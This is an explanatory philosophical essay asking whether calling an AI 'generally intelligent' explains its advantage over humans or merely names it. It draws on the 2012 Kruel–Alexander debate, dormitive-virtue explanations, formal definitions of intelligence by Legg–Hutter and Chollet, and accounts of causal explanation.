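# Does "general intelligence" explain an AI system's advantage over humans, or only name it?

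## The claim that an AI would win because it is intelligent, and the complaint against it

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can learn to do well in a very wide range of domains, most of which its makers did not build into it. People who expect such a system to outdo humans at science, business or war often explain why in one line, saying it "would have a genuine intelligence advantage". Critics answer that this only renames the advantage. Defenders compare it with "the cheetah won because it was fast", which few people would call empty even though it leaves out the cheetah's muscles. The dispute matters because arguments about the danger from advanced AI often rely on that one line.

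General intelligence, as both sides use the term, is ability across many domains, mostly through skills that are not built in. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, and neither can learn to build what the other builds. Humans can learn to build both, and they can also learn chess, law and submarine warfare, for which they have no instinct. "General" describes how many domains an ability covers, not how strong it is, so a general system could still do worse than a person at everything. An advantage here means a tendency to beat humans in a stated kind of contest, rather than any particular win.

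Some people define intelligence by success itself. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel's subtitle draws the same conclusion about Stalin. Under this definition, saying that an AI achieves its goals because it is intelligent is nearly circular.

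### A sentence about Rome

The sentence about the intelligence advantage comes from a 2012 exchange on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Many of its members had learned their way of arguing from the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety research. Alexander Kruel, who posted there as XiXiDu, doubted the forum's warnings. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* he had complained that believers in catastrophic risk treated intelligence as "a black box, a cornucopia".

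Early in 2012, in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, Kruel illustrated the doubt with a thought experiment in which 100 renowned scientists and military strategists travel back in time to fight the Roman Empire. The group represents an AI's initial resources, its knowledge represents what the AI could work out by thinking, its machine guns represent the supercomputer, and Rome represents today's society. Kruel expected the visitors to fail. The Romans would adapt, and the visitors would run out of ammunition and be unable to make more, just as nobody can make a smartphone without a whole technological civilization.

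The blogger Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, replied in *How would you take over Rome* that the analogy has two faults. Modern people have more knowledge and better tools than the Romans had, but not much more raw intelligence, whereas an AI would have "a genuine intelligence advantage". Modern civilization also gives a genius more ways to cause chaos, such as hacking a nuclear launch system.

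Alexander still thought Rome might serve as an upper bound on how hard a takeover would be, and he posed it as a puzzle. The player arrives in AD 1 with all human knowledge as of 2012, the tactical genius of a Caesar or Napoleon and unlimited willpower, and must become emperor or conquer the city. Many of the answers relied on knowledge, using penicillin, the horse collar, the printing press or accurate prophecies for the future emperor Tiberius. That fits Alexander's objection well, because a time traveller who wins this way wins by knowing more than the Romans rather than by thinking better than they did.

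In its original context, the sentence contrasted intelligence with knowledge and tools. Kruel's next post left out that contrast.

### Kruel's complaint

In *The Futility of Intelligence*, published on 15 March 2012, Kruel wrote that he had lost track of how often he had heard people say that an AGI would have an intelligence advantage "as if that explained its advantage". He objected that accepting this claim gives a person no new expectations about real AI systems. He also objected that the hypothesis "has no moving parts", by which he meant that it contains no detailed internal model in which someone could imagine changing one part and work out the effects.

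Kruel accepted explanations that do contain such a model. For example, one can explain how a machine sorted a list by saying that it ran quicksort, which picks one element, divides the rest into smaller and larger, and repeats the process on each group. A reader can use that description to predict what the machine will do with another list and roughly how long it will take. A reader told only that a "thinking machine" sorted the list has no basis for those predictions. Kruel also suggested deleting the word "intelligence" from a sentence, or replacing it with "magic", to show that the sentence loses nothing. He cited the psychologist Robert Sternberg's remark that there seem to be almost as many definitions of intelligence as experts asked to define it.

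Kruel had copied, nearly line by line, a text that regular readers of the forum would have recognised, Yudkowsky's *The Futility of Emergence* (2007). It attacks people who think they have explained something by calling it "emergent", meaning that it arises from the interaction of many simpler parts. Both posts open with phlogiston and vitalism, two discarded theories that attributed fire to a special substance and life to a special force. Yudkowsky accepted "X emerges from Y" where Y is a specific model, as when gravity arises from the curvature of spacetime according to general relativity, and Kruel accepted "X computes algorithm Y". Where Yudkowsky complained about the stock phrase "Intelligence is an emergent phenomenon!", Kruel substituted the intelligence advantage and kept the charges that followed.

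The copying was itself an argument. Yudkowsky had taught his readers to distrust words that satisfy curiosity without changing what anyone expects to see, and Kruel was asking them to apply that rule to the word on which their own warnings depended. Consistency does oblige them to apply it. It does not settle the result, because the two words differ. Yudkowsky's first charge was that "emergent", taken literally, fits everything larger than a quark, so that calling a market crash emergent rules nothing out. "Intelligent" does not fit everything. Stones are not intelligent, and some generals are less so than others, so Kruel's version of this charge is the weakest part of the copy. (Yudkowsky's original has its critics too: *Reply to The Futility of Emergence* maintains that to call consciousness emergent is to convey more than that it is a phenomenon.)

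The complaint that the explanation describes no mechanism applies much better to the claim about AI. People who said in 2012 that an AGI would win because of its intelligence generally had no model of what would go on inside it.

### Alexander's reply

Alexander answered in the comments under *The Futility of Intelligence* by comparing "intelligent" to "fast". A cheetah might win a race because it had a head start, because its competitors were not trying, or because it cheated. Someone who learns that it won because it was fast can rule out those reasons, and so has learned something. In the same way, "General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent" attributes the Confederate commander's victories to tactical genius rather than to overwhelming numbers, better technology or luck.

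Neither explanation reaches the most basic level, and Alexander did not think it had to. The cheetah's limb muscles and metabolism in turn explain its speed, and the connections in Lee's brain probably explain his intelligence. But nobody complains when a historian explains the First World War without starting from the electrons in the brain of Gavrilo Princip, the assassin whose shots set it off. Alexander's own criterion was that an explanation is empty if it explains something on one level by referring to something on the same level.

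He then returned to the Rome example, writing that if we can say Lee won because he was intelligent, we can also say an AI would conquer Rome because it was intelligent. He also restored the contrast Kruel had dropped, between a modern human in Rome and an AI. The modern human would be like a Lee who was no great tactician but had plasma rifles and knew all the North's moves in advance. An AI might have advantages of that sort and also be more intelligent.

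Alexander took intelligence to be an explanatory variable, as speed is in a race. An explanatory variable is a quantity whose differences account for differences in an outcome, so changing it would change the outcome. In his post, Kruel treated intelligence as a label, a word that names or sums up an outcome without adding information about why it came about.

Kruel soon gave up that position. In the same thread, he told Alexander that his whole point had been that nobody can estimate "the probability and magnitude of the advantage" from something as vague as intelligence. Two days after the first post, he published *Reply to Yvain on 'The Futility of Intelligence'*, in which he granted that "intelligence" has "some explanatory power", as "technology" does. He now compared the use of the word to the use of "tech" by the writers of *Star Trek*. According to Ron Moore, who was one of them,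 they would resolve a plot by typing "tech" into the script and leave science consultants to supply the proper words. Kruel called the use of "intelligence" in evaluating risks from AI equally misleading.

This is a different and better complaint. A word can carry some information but far too little to support a forecast. One commenter illustrated the distinction with lost keys. "Your keys exist!" is useless to someone looking for them, but it still has meaning, since it would be important to learn that they didn't exist.

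Kruel also told Alexander that "it is seldom intelligence that makes people win", arguing that very high IQ does not go with might and power. That objection is hard to reconcile with the original post. If it can be false that a person won through intelligence, then saying that they did makes a claim about the cause of the win. Kruel may not have meant the two objections to fit together. In *Breaking the vicious cycle*, where he later withdrew from his quarrel with the forum, he said he had written most of his posts and comments "in a tearing hurry".

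### Three questions under one sentence

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing three questions: why a system won a particular contest, why it tends to win many kinds of contests, and what happens inside it to produce its moves. A good answer to one may not answer another. Talk of an AGI's advantage raises the second question.

Alexander's own examples shift between them. His cheetah runs a single race, Lee wins a series of battles, and the AI has an edge in more or less everything. Another commenter pressed on the step from battles to everything. Suppose a general wins four evenly matched battles in a row and declares himself a genius. Among equally competent generals, one in sixteen would do as well by luck. Alexander replied with a quick calculation: if skill and luck started out equally likely, the chance that the general is skilled is now about 93%. (Assuming that a skilled general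 always wins, the exact figure is 16/17, or 94%.)

The commenter pointed out that the general's skill might be confined to battles, and doubted that being a general and playing chess share much knowledge. A gift for tactics would explain all four victories but give no reason to expect the general to win at chess or in politics. Alexander conceded that generals had perhaps been the wrong example. He argued instead that humans did not evolve one mental module for chess and another for submarine tactics, so people attribute human success at both, where dogs and apes fail, to general intelligence.

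An explanation of why someone wins many contests can also fail to explain a single win. In Alexander's joking example, a brilliant general may owe today's victory to a meteorite that struck the enemy's command post. Another commenter observed that even when intelligence did decide the battle, saying so doesn't explain what this general did differently from his equally skilled rivals.

How a system wins is a separate question. One participant defended the disputed sentence by specifying the advantage it refers to. The AI is better at working out what to do with its "end effector" (the hand or tool that acts on the world), rather than having a better one. That is informative, but it doesn't explain the inner workings, as the same person admitted, "We don't know how it works." Another compared the word "intelligence" to "iron ore" before modern chemistry. People could describe the rock and say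 that a certain process produced iron from it, but calling it ore did not explain why. Conversely, quicksort is a complete account of how a machine sorts a list, but nobody could learn from it whether the machine would beat a person at anything else.

Kruel's demand mixes the same two questions. He wanted to know how probable and how large an AI's advantage would be, which is a question about its record over many contests. But the only kind of explanation his first post accepts is a specified algorithm, which is an account of how a system works. He did not argue that forecasting the advantage requires such an account.

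Alexander's analogy also has a gap. Speed explains the cheetah's win because it is a single property that can be measured with a stopwatch before the race, and an animal that is fast in one sprint is generally fast in the next. "Intelligent" would explain an advantage over humans in chess, commerce and war together only if some property of a mind were related to those contests as speed is to races. Alexander inferred that such a property exists by comparing humans with other animals, while Kruel doubted it because of how clever people fare among other people.

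## When a word only renames what it is meant to explain

Kruel thought he had found an empty answer of the kind philosophers call a dormitive explanation. Such an explanation accounts for an effect by citing a power to produce that effect, as in "opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-causing power". The name comes from Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), in which a hypochondriac takes a mock medical exam. When a doctor asks him why opium makes people sleep, he answers in comic Latin that it contains a dormitive virtue, whose nature is to make the senses drowsy. The chorus praises the answer and welcomes him into the profession.

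Seventeenth-century writers liked to mock such explanations. Pascal, according to *La vertu dormitive de l'opium* (2012), made fun of the "opening virtue" of a key and the "attractive virtue" of a hook. The same essay says the mistake is to cite a power that can be described only by its result. The philosopher Elanor Taylor, in *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle*, collects more serious versions of the complaint. Locke thought that explaining digestion by a faculty amounts to saying that it "is performed by something that is able to digest". Malebranche objected that philosophers gave fire a separate faculty for each of its effects, such as drying, hardening and softening things.

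In *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, Bruiger (2021) applies the joke to AI. People observe clever behaviour and infer an inner capacity responsible for it, but they still know little more than Molière's candidate did.

But Taylor does not think the candidate's answer is always worthless. Saying that Laura fell asleep faster than Sarah because Laura had taken opium, which has a dormitive virtue, is informative, since it attributes the difference to the opium rather than to a dull evening or a bad night before. Most of the controversy concerns the general statement that opium reliably causes sleep because of its dormitive virtue. The explanation is circular if the virtue is just the fact that opium reliably causes sleep, and if the virtue is something more, it is mysterious. In Taylor's view, an explanation has to report something the effect depends on, and no theory of explanation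 can settle whether the dormitive virtue qualifies, because that is a question about opium.

This distinction matters for Alexander's defence. "Lee won his battles because he was intelligent" resembles the statement about Laura because it identifies one difference between two sides. "An AGI would beat humans at most things because it is intelligent" has the general form, which is much harder to defend.

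### The charge as an argument

One can set out the charge of circularity in three steps:

1. People attribute intelligence to a system on the evidence of its successes.
2. Something inferred only from a success cannot explain that success.
3. So "it won because it is intelligent" explains nothing.

The first premise is roughly true of generals. A commenter under *The Futility of Intelligence* observed that one can count an army's soldiers and enter the number in a simulation of the battle, but tactical ability is hard to quantify except by pitting generals against each other repeatedly and seeing who wins. Alexander suggested other evidence, including the general's grades at West Point, his skill at chess and wargames, and whether other generals thought his tactics brilliant or stupid. Anyone who uses that evidence is not inferring the general's skill from his victories alone.

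People also withhold the word "intelligent" from things that succeed. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, pointed out that a large enough look-up table, with a reply to every possible input, could in principle pass any test conducted by keyboard. Nobody would call the table intelligent. It might have to be larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin's point was conceptual. He thinks we attribute intelligence to other people because we have reason to believe they produce their answers in something like the way we do. If he is right, calling something intelligent makes a claim about how it succeeded, and that claim can be false even when every answer is correct.

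The second premise is false as it stands. A walker who finds snowshoe tracks infers that someone passed that way. The tracks may be the only evidence of this person, but the person still explains them, because a person and a set of tracks are different things. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel called such explanations "self-evidencing". The mistake is to confuse the evidence for a claim with its meaning. The premise would be true if it said that a word which *means* success cannot explain success. Whether "intelligent" is such a word depends on how the speaker defines it.

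Someone who infers intelligence from a single win alone may have the right explanation but cannot rule out luck. The explanation is then poorly supported, which is a lesser fault than explaining nothing.

### Deleting "intelligence" or replacing it with "magic"

Kruel's deletion test is a quicker way to find an empty word: delete it and see whether the sentence loses any meaning. In his first example, an AI takes over the world by using its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology. Without the reference to intelligence, the AI takes over the world by inventing nanotechnology. In his second, a friendly AI uses its superhuman intelligence to "extrapolate the coherent volition of humanity", which roughly means working out what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Deleting the reference to intelligence changes almost nothing here either.

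Good explanations fail the same test. In "The weightlifter won by using her great strength to lift 150 kilograms", the mention of her strength can be deleted without losing anything, because lifting 150 kilograms already implies it. Yet her strength is plainly why she won. The test detects redundancy, and a word that explains the result can still be redundant if the rest of the sentence implies it.

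One commenter made this point by changing Kruel's example. In the new version, the AI uses its superhuman intelligence to seize power through something "totally unforeseeable by us meatbags". Without the mention of intelligence, the claim is that the AI will take over by doing something totally unforeseeable. This time the deletion loses something, because only a few of the many things nobody can foresee would put an AI in charge of the world. If ten plans in a million would work, a system that chose at random would find one about once in 100,000 tries. A system that reliably finds one must have something the random chooser lacks, and in the commenter's words, "we need a name for that something".

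This is a good reply to the deletion test, though it concedes part of Kruel's case. The word "intelligence" adds that the AI's success would not be a fluke, but it doesn't explain how the AI would tell the ten good plans from the rest, so in this sentence it stands for whatever selects the plans.

Kruel's other test was to substitute "magic". His examples were an AI that uses its superior intelligence to become the world's sole power within weeks, and one that uses the internet to gain physical manipulators. He suggested that the versions with and without "magic" might fit "exactly the same set of outcomes". In general they do not, as another commenter's remarks about checkers show. Checkers is a draw with perfect play, so a person who had looked up the solution could draw against any opponent, however intelligent. A magician could still win, because magic, unlike intelligence, is not limited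 to finding the good moves that exist.

The substitution does more damage to the sentences Kruel chose. People who predicted world domination within weeks had seldom worked out what good moves were available in that time or how long each would take, and without such limits, "intelligence" explains no more than "magic" would.

The comparison with iron ore suggests a less critical view of the word "intelligence". Before modern chemistry, "ore" named something real that nobody could yet explain, and the commenter who drew the comparison thought "intelligence" does the same. Another participant then suggested an explanation: "Approximation of Solomonoff induction?" Solomonoff induction is an idealised mathematical method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and favours the simple ones. The first commenter replied that this was "just another description of the results that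 intelligence obtains".

Even on this account, the word is informative. The same commenter thought that crediting a hypothetical superintelligence with an advantage in taking over Rome amounts to claiming that intelligence would be useful there, while heavy lifting or seeing in the dark would matter little. Similarly, a prospector who knows no chemistry can still say which rocks are worth carrying home. The commenter's more serious doubt was whether any of our descriptions of intelligence picks out a real division in the world, as "iron ore" turned out to do.

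### Intelligence as success in many environments

The best-known formal definition in AI looks as though it should be an easy target for the charge of circularity. In Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The two researchers had collected more than 70 earlier definitions, as *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) recounts, and they took this to be the common core. They then turned it into a formula:

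Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, which may be a program, a person or anything else that responds to what it observes. An environment μ is any computable situation that sends the agent observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Υ, the agent's universal intelligence, is therefore a weighted sum of its successes.

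An agent can get a high score even if it fails in the most complex environment. Suppose there are only ten environments, with complexities of one to ten bits and weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/1024. An agent that earns 0.9 in each of the first nine collects about 0.898 from them. Its final score will be about 0.898 if it earns 0 in the tenth and about 0.899 if it earns 1.

So success in nine environments does not entail success in the tenth, though it may predict it. If agents that do well in the first nine usually do well in the tenth, a tester has good reason to expect this agent to succeed there, but could be wrong. If it does succeed, someone might explain this by the same ability that brought it through the other nine, and that explanation could have been false. An agent with nine look-up tables, one per environment, would also have scored 0.898 on the first nine, but would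 have had no prospect of success in the tenth.

Legg and Hutter give an example in which the intelligent choice fails and an unintelligent one succeeds. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth round any sensible player is saying yes every time, but in that round the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes. A player not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter count a choice as intelligent if it is the one most likely to succeed given what the player knows, even when it ends badly.

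A system can also rank lower on Υ and still win a particular contest. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has a very low Υ because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter place it below a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards, even though Deep Blue would easily beat that learner at chess.

Under this definition, "it won because it is intelligent" is not a tautology when it refers to one win. But it is circular to say that an agent does well across all environments because its Υ is high, since Υ measures how well it does across all environments. An AGI's supposed advantage over humans is very close to that kind of all-round success, so here "intelligent" is only a label. Legg and Hutter would probably not object. Their formula puts no limits on what goes on inside the agent, and they describe intelligence as the "effect" of capacities such as reasoning,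 planning and learning, so those capacities would explain the success.

Nor can anyone compute a real system's Υ exactly, because it depends on K, which no program can compute in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls this the major downside, since it makes the measure unsuitable for directly evaluating real agents.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet separates intelligence from success much more sharply. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, how much experience it has had and how far the tasks differ from that experience. He calls skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence". Developers can also give a system skill by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data.

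Chollet makes "how far the tasks differ" precise with a ratio. It starts from the shortest program that does as well as possible in training. The difficulty is the length of the shortest set of instructions that would turn this program into one that passes the test, divided by the length of the shortest program that passes the test. A ratio of 0 means that the training solution already passes, so the test requires no adaptation.

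Suppose two systems learn the same new game from the same starting knowledge. One wins 70% of its matches against a fixed opponent after 100 practice games, and the other wins 90% after a million. The second system is the better player and would probably win if they met, but the first may well be more intelligent in Chollet's sense. In that sense, "It won because it is intelligent" is a substantial claim, since a system can also win because it had far more practice.

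Chollet's definition has more content, but that brings a drawback for anyone worried about AI. If a system can beat humans through sheer quantity of training, its advantage may owe little to intelligence as Chollet defines it, yet be just as large. Chollet also ties intelligence to a chosen range of tasks, with human abilities as the reference, and rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale. A high score would then support predictions only about contests within that range.

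### Feser on "cognitive tasks"

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes. They used a common definition of general intelligence based on what a system can do, which requires it to manage "almost all cognitive tasks" that people can. Johnson, summarising the article for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence (adequate conversation, expert problem solving and revolutionary scientific discovery) and reports that leading language models had already met the first two.

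Chen and his co-authors also rejected the idea that slow learning counts against a system. They argued that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is as good a player as one who took one year. That is true of chess playing, but Chollet would answer that they were confusing the skill with the intelligence that acquired it.

In Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser criticizes the definition. He points out that in one common usage a "cognitive" task means one that requires intelligence, which would make the definition circular. He adds that the definition cannot distinguish intelligence from mimicry, and that it lists consequences of intelligence instead of describing intelligence itself. He holds that intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one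 proposition to another.

The article can easily escape the charge of circularity by dropping the word "cognitive" and keeping its list of domains: mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. But if "generally intelligent" means "able to do these tasks", calling a system generally intelligent can't explain why it can do them. Feser's complaint about things that follow from intelligence is therefore better than the charge of circularity. To explain mathematical ability, a definition of intelligence must mention something other than mathematical ability, as Feser's at least does.

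The objection about mimicry matters less here because it concerns whether a system deserves to be called generally intelligent. A system that only mimicked a strategist, but did it well enough to win, would still have an advantage in war. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to Chen and colleagues that Marcus hosts, also raises an objection about the name, arguing that success on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) does not entail general intelligence.

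### The same quarrel in psychology

Psychologists debated whether intelligence explains human performance long before LessWrong took up the same question about machines. In *Intelligence as an explanation* (*British Journal of Psychology*, 1988), Michael Howe argued that the word "intelligence" describes how well people perform but doesn't explain why. Ten years later, in *Can IQ change?*, Howe contrasted the view that "intelligence" is an abstract noun for the state of being intelligent with the view that it refers to an inherent quality that causes people to be intelligent to varying degrees.

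Howe thought the second view would be more credible if IQ could not be changed, and he collected evidence that it does change. In some studies, adopted children's IQs averaged around 20 points higher than those of their biological parents and siblings. Some replied that early schooling programmes had produced only small gains. Howe answered that a typical two-month programme gave a child about 180 hours of teaching, while a committed young musician needs around 3,000 hours to reach the top amateur grade.

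That is a fair argument against fatalism about IQ, but it does little to show that intelligence explains nothing. Muscular strength also changes with training, and it explains why some people can lift more than others. If anything, an explanatory variable ought to be changeable, because calling it explanatory means that changing it would change the outcome.

Robert Sternberg, the psychologist whose remark about definitions Kruel quoted, replied to Howe in the same journal in 1988. *Explaining away intelligence* defended the word's use in explanations. Much of Sternberg's research in those years tried to identify the mental processes behind test performance, and an account of those processes would do more than rename the scores. Howe's rejoinder warned against inferring causes from correlations. Sternberg's position became harder to defend when he later defined intelligence, in a passage Legg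 and Hutter quote, as "your skill in achieving whatever it is you want to attain". Saying that someone attained what they wanted because they had this skill is very close to the explanation in Molière that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

Edwin Boring's notorious 1923 definition of intelligence as what intelligence tests measure is more useful than Sternberg's in this respect. On Boring's definition, it is empty to say that a woman did well on the test because of her intelligence, but not that she became a good engineer because of it, since the test didn't consist of engineering. *General intelligence is central to many forms of talent* (1998), a commentary on work by Howe and his colleagues, makes the second kind of claim when it maintains that high scores on a valid test provide a basis for talented performance in fields from engineering to the humanities.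 That claim could turn out to be false, unlike the explanation that opium causes sleep because it has a dormitive virtue.

### "Survival of the fittest"

Biologists have faced a similar charge over "survival of the fittest", a phrase Darwin took from Herbert Spencer. If the fittest organisms are those that survive and reproduce, the phrase means "survival of the survivors", and natural selection explains nothing.

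The usual answer treats fitness as a disposition, a property defined by what a thing would do in given conditions. A glass, for example, can be fragile without ever breaking. In 1979 the philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty proposed that an organism's fitness is, roughly, the number of offspring it can be expected to leave in a given environment, which may differ from the number it actually leaves. In a standard illustration, lightning kills one identical twin, and the other goes on to have a large family. The twins were equally fit, but one was lucky. Similarly, the survivor of Legg and Hutter's game with the $10 notes was lucky rather than clever.

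Suppose that one animal has equal chances of leaving 0, 2 or 4 offspring, and another has equal chances of leaving 0, 1 or 2. Their fitnesses, meaning their expected numbers of offspring, are 2 and 1. If the outcomes are independent, there are nine equally likely combinations. The fitter animal leaves more offspring in five of them, fewer in two and the same number in the other two. So being fitter doesn't guarantee that an animal will leave more offspring. In a large population, though, the fitter type will almost certainly become more common, which makes fitness useful for prediction.

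Feser defends Molière's candidate along similar lines in *The Last Superstition*. He argues that saying opium has a power to cause sleep means that the sleep comes from opium's nature and is not an accident, whatever chemists later discover about the details. This claim is true and not quite trivial. The commenter who wrote about unforeseeable plans used "intelligence" to make a similarly modest claim.

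Treating a word as the name of a disposition removes the tautology but may not make a good explanation. As Taylor reports, the philosopher Elliott Sober argued that fitness cannot explain certain outcomes even if it causes them, because the explanation would be dormitive. Biologists can give a better explanation when they know what makes an animal fit. For example, they can estimate a moth's chances of survival by comparing its colouring with the local tree bark, before seeing whether a bird eats it. For an AI system, the equivalent would be evidence of intelligence other than the wins being explained, such as its results on unrelated tasks or facts about how it works.

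### Hanson on "betterness"

The economist Robin Hanson made a broader charge in June 2011, nine months before Kruel's post. In *The Betterness Explosion*, he criticized the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI could repeatedly use its intelligence to make itself more intelligent and soon leave humans far behind. He imagined people who feared a machine that had discovered the general principles of "betterness" and used them to make itself ever better. Few would take that fear seriously, he argued, because "better" mostly reflects what we want from things. Hanson thought that people who feared an intelligence explosion were using "intelligence" in much the same way.

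A critic in the comments called the comparison between intelligence and betterness ridiculous. The critic argued that better cars and better cups of tea have no mechanism in common, so a general theory of betterness is only a string of words. But it is reasonable, on this view, to look for a mechanism that supports many kinds of intelligent behaviour. Hanson replied that theories of betterness can exist but "are unlikely to add great power", and that a comprehensive theory of intelligence would be much the same.

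How well the charge fits depends on the definition. Legg and Hutter's Υ is close to a measure of being better at everything, and it would be defined even if an agent's successes had nothing in common. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency of learning, a narrower property that a very successful system might lack. Hanson's objection is also compatible with Alexander's point about Lee. Tactical brilliance may well explain Lee's victories, but if skill at war has almost nothing in common with skill at commerce, there is no single property an AI could increase to beat humans at both.

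## Explaining at the same level and at a lower level

Alexander's defence of "it won because it is intelligent" relied on his rule that explaining something by something else on the same level is empty. A same-level explanation cites a property of the whole system, such as speed or skill. A lower-level explanation cites the system's parts and how they work together to produce what the system does. Taken literally, the rule makes every same-level explanation empty, including Alexander's example of the cheetah.

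### What is wrong with Alexander's rule

When a moving billiard ball hits a stationary one, the second ball rolls away because the first had momentum. Cause and effect both belong to whole balls, and the explanation is good. The philosopher Max Kistler, who uses this example in *Cognitive Abilities as Macroscopic Dispositional Properties*, adds that such explanations can be false. If the moving ball was red, it would be a mistake to say that was why the other rolled away.

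An explanation of the First World War that starts with Gavrilo Princip's shots also stays on one level, since an assassination and a war are both events among people and governments. Likewise, the cheetah's speed and its victory both belong to the whole animal.

An explanation can also move down a level and still be empty, as when someone says that opium causes sleep because it consists of tiny sleep-causing particles. In *On Intelligence*, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2025) makes a similar complaint about theories that trace a person's intelligence to will, agency, memory or identity. He argues that they postulate something inside the person that already has the capacity they are meant to explain, and he compares them to homunculus theories, in which a little man in the head does the seeing or thinking.

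The real fault in a dormitive explanation is that the cause and the effect are not independent of each other. The philosophers Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer made independence an explicit requirement in 1987. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* lists their four conditions for saying that one event's being F brought about another's being G:

1. The first event caused the second.
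2. The first was F and the second was G.
3. If the first had not been F, the second would not have been G.
4. Being F and being G are logically and metaphysically independent.

An explanation of the cheetah's win can pass or fail the fourth condition, depending on its wording. "It won because it covered the course in the least time" is empty, because that is what winning a race means. "It won because it can run at 100 kilometres an hour" is informative, because an animal with that top speed could still lose by stumbling or meeting a faster one. Both explanations refer to the whole animal, so Alexander's rule cannot separate them. He probably wanted to draw this distinction and took the level to be the problem because dormitive explanations so often stay on one level.

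"Intelligent" is a harder case than "can run at 100 kilometres an hour", because its meaning is partly about success. Kistler treats "Mary is intelligent" as roughly equivalent to a series of conditionals, such as "if someone gave Mary a complex mathematical problem, she would easily solve it". Like Taylor, he distinguishes general statements from particular ones. It is true by definition that fragile things generally break when they fall, but not that a particular vase broke because it was fragile, since a fragile vase can land on a sprung floor and survive.

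Kistler also says we learn two things from "it broke because it was fragile". The first is that the cause lay in the glass rather than in its surroundings. If the cause had been a mine on the floor, a sturdy glass would have broken too. The second is something about how the glass broke, because a fragile glass does not break the way an explosive one would. Alexander had already made the first point about Lee. The second also applies to him, since "Lee won because he was intelligent" suggests that he won by planning rather than by, say, inspiring his men.

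### Why it won and how it wins

The philosopher James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) gives the best-known account of causal explanation. For Woodward, one variable causes another if changing the first alone would change the second. He calls such a change an intervention. In a rough equivalent from horse racing, officials handicap the better horses by putting lead weights in their saddles. If a favourite that used to win now loses, its speed was why it had been winning. If the officials had also moved it to a worse starting position, nobody could tell which change was responsible. On Woodward's account, explaining an outcome means giving information about how it would have differed if its causes had been different.

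The same test can pick out which property of an event mattered. In an example from *Epiphenomenalism for Functionalists* (Beebee 2017), John says hello to Jane in an unusually jaunty way. She says hello back and is surprised. If John had used his usual dour tone, she would still have replied but would not have been surprised. So the jauntiness explains her surprise but not her reply.

Explaining how something works is a different task, which the philosopher Robert Cummins illustrated in 1975 with an assembly line. To explain how a factory can produce cars, we break the job into simpler tasks that individual workers or machines can do, and show how doing them in the right order produces a car. The explanation is better when the tasks are much simpler than the ability they explain. Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, later proposed a test for whether something is a working part of a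 mechanism. Changing the part should change what the whole does, and making the whole do something should change what the part does.

A cheetah's speed is the length of its stride multiplied by the number of strides per second. At seven metres a stride and four strides a second, it runs at 28 metres per second, or about 100 kilometres an hour. Its long legs and flexible spine help explain the length of the stride. Running at that speed just is taking strides of that length at that rate, so the strides do not cause the speed in the way that the speed causes the cheetah to win a race. Philosophers call explaining the speed by the strides a constitutive explanation.

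The cheetah's speed explains why it won, and its strides, legs and spine explain how it runs so fast. Knowing everything about the cheetah's body would not be enough to explain why it won. We would also need to know something about the other runners, since the same legs would have lost to a faster animal. Facts about the cheetah's parts can also help explain why it won. With a stiffer spine it might have lost, but only because it would have been slower.

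In a 2000 essay, Cummins also argued that when psychologists discover that people reliably behave in a certain way, they have usually found something that needs explaining rather than an explanation. This supports Kruel's demand for a mechanism. If an AGI can outdo humans at most things, that ability itself needs explaining. But the cheetah's speed also needs explaining, and it still explains why the cheetah won.

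### When the higher-level explanation is better

Some philosophers have argued that moving to a lower level can make an explanation worse. In a lecture published in 1975, Hilary Putnam described a board with a square hole and a round hole, each an inch across. A cubical peg slightly less than an inch high goes through the square hole but not the round one. One could try to explain this by calculating every possible path of every particle in the peg and the board. Putnam thought it far better to say that the board and the peg are rigid and that the peg is too wide for the round hole.

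From the geometry, we can work out exactly what would happen if the peg were different. Putnam's peg is 15/16 of an inch on each side, so the diagonal of its square face is about 1.33 inches, which is too long for the round hole. Shaving the sides down to 0.7 inches would shorten the diagonal to 0.99 inches, and the peg would go through. Replacing the wood with steel would make no difference. We could not learn either fact from the calculation for the particles of one wooden peg alone.

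Stephen Yablo's principle of proportionality makes a similar point about causes. In his 1992 example, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet triangle. "Because it was scarlet" is true in a way but too specific, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one. "Because it was coloured" is too general, since the pigeon would have ignored a green one. "Because it was red" includes only what made the difference.

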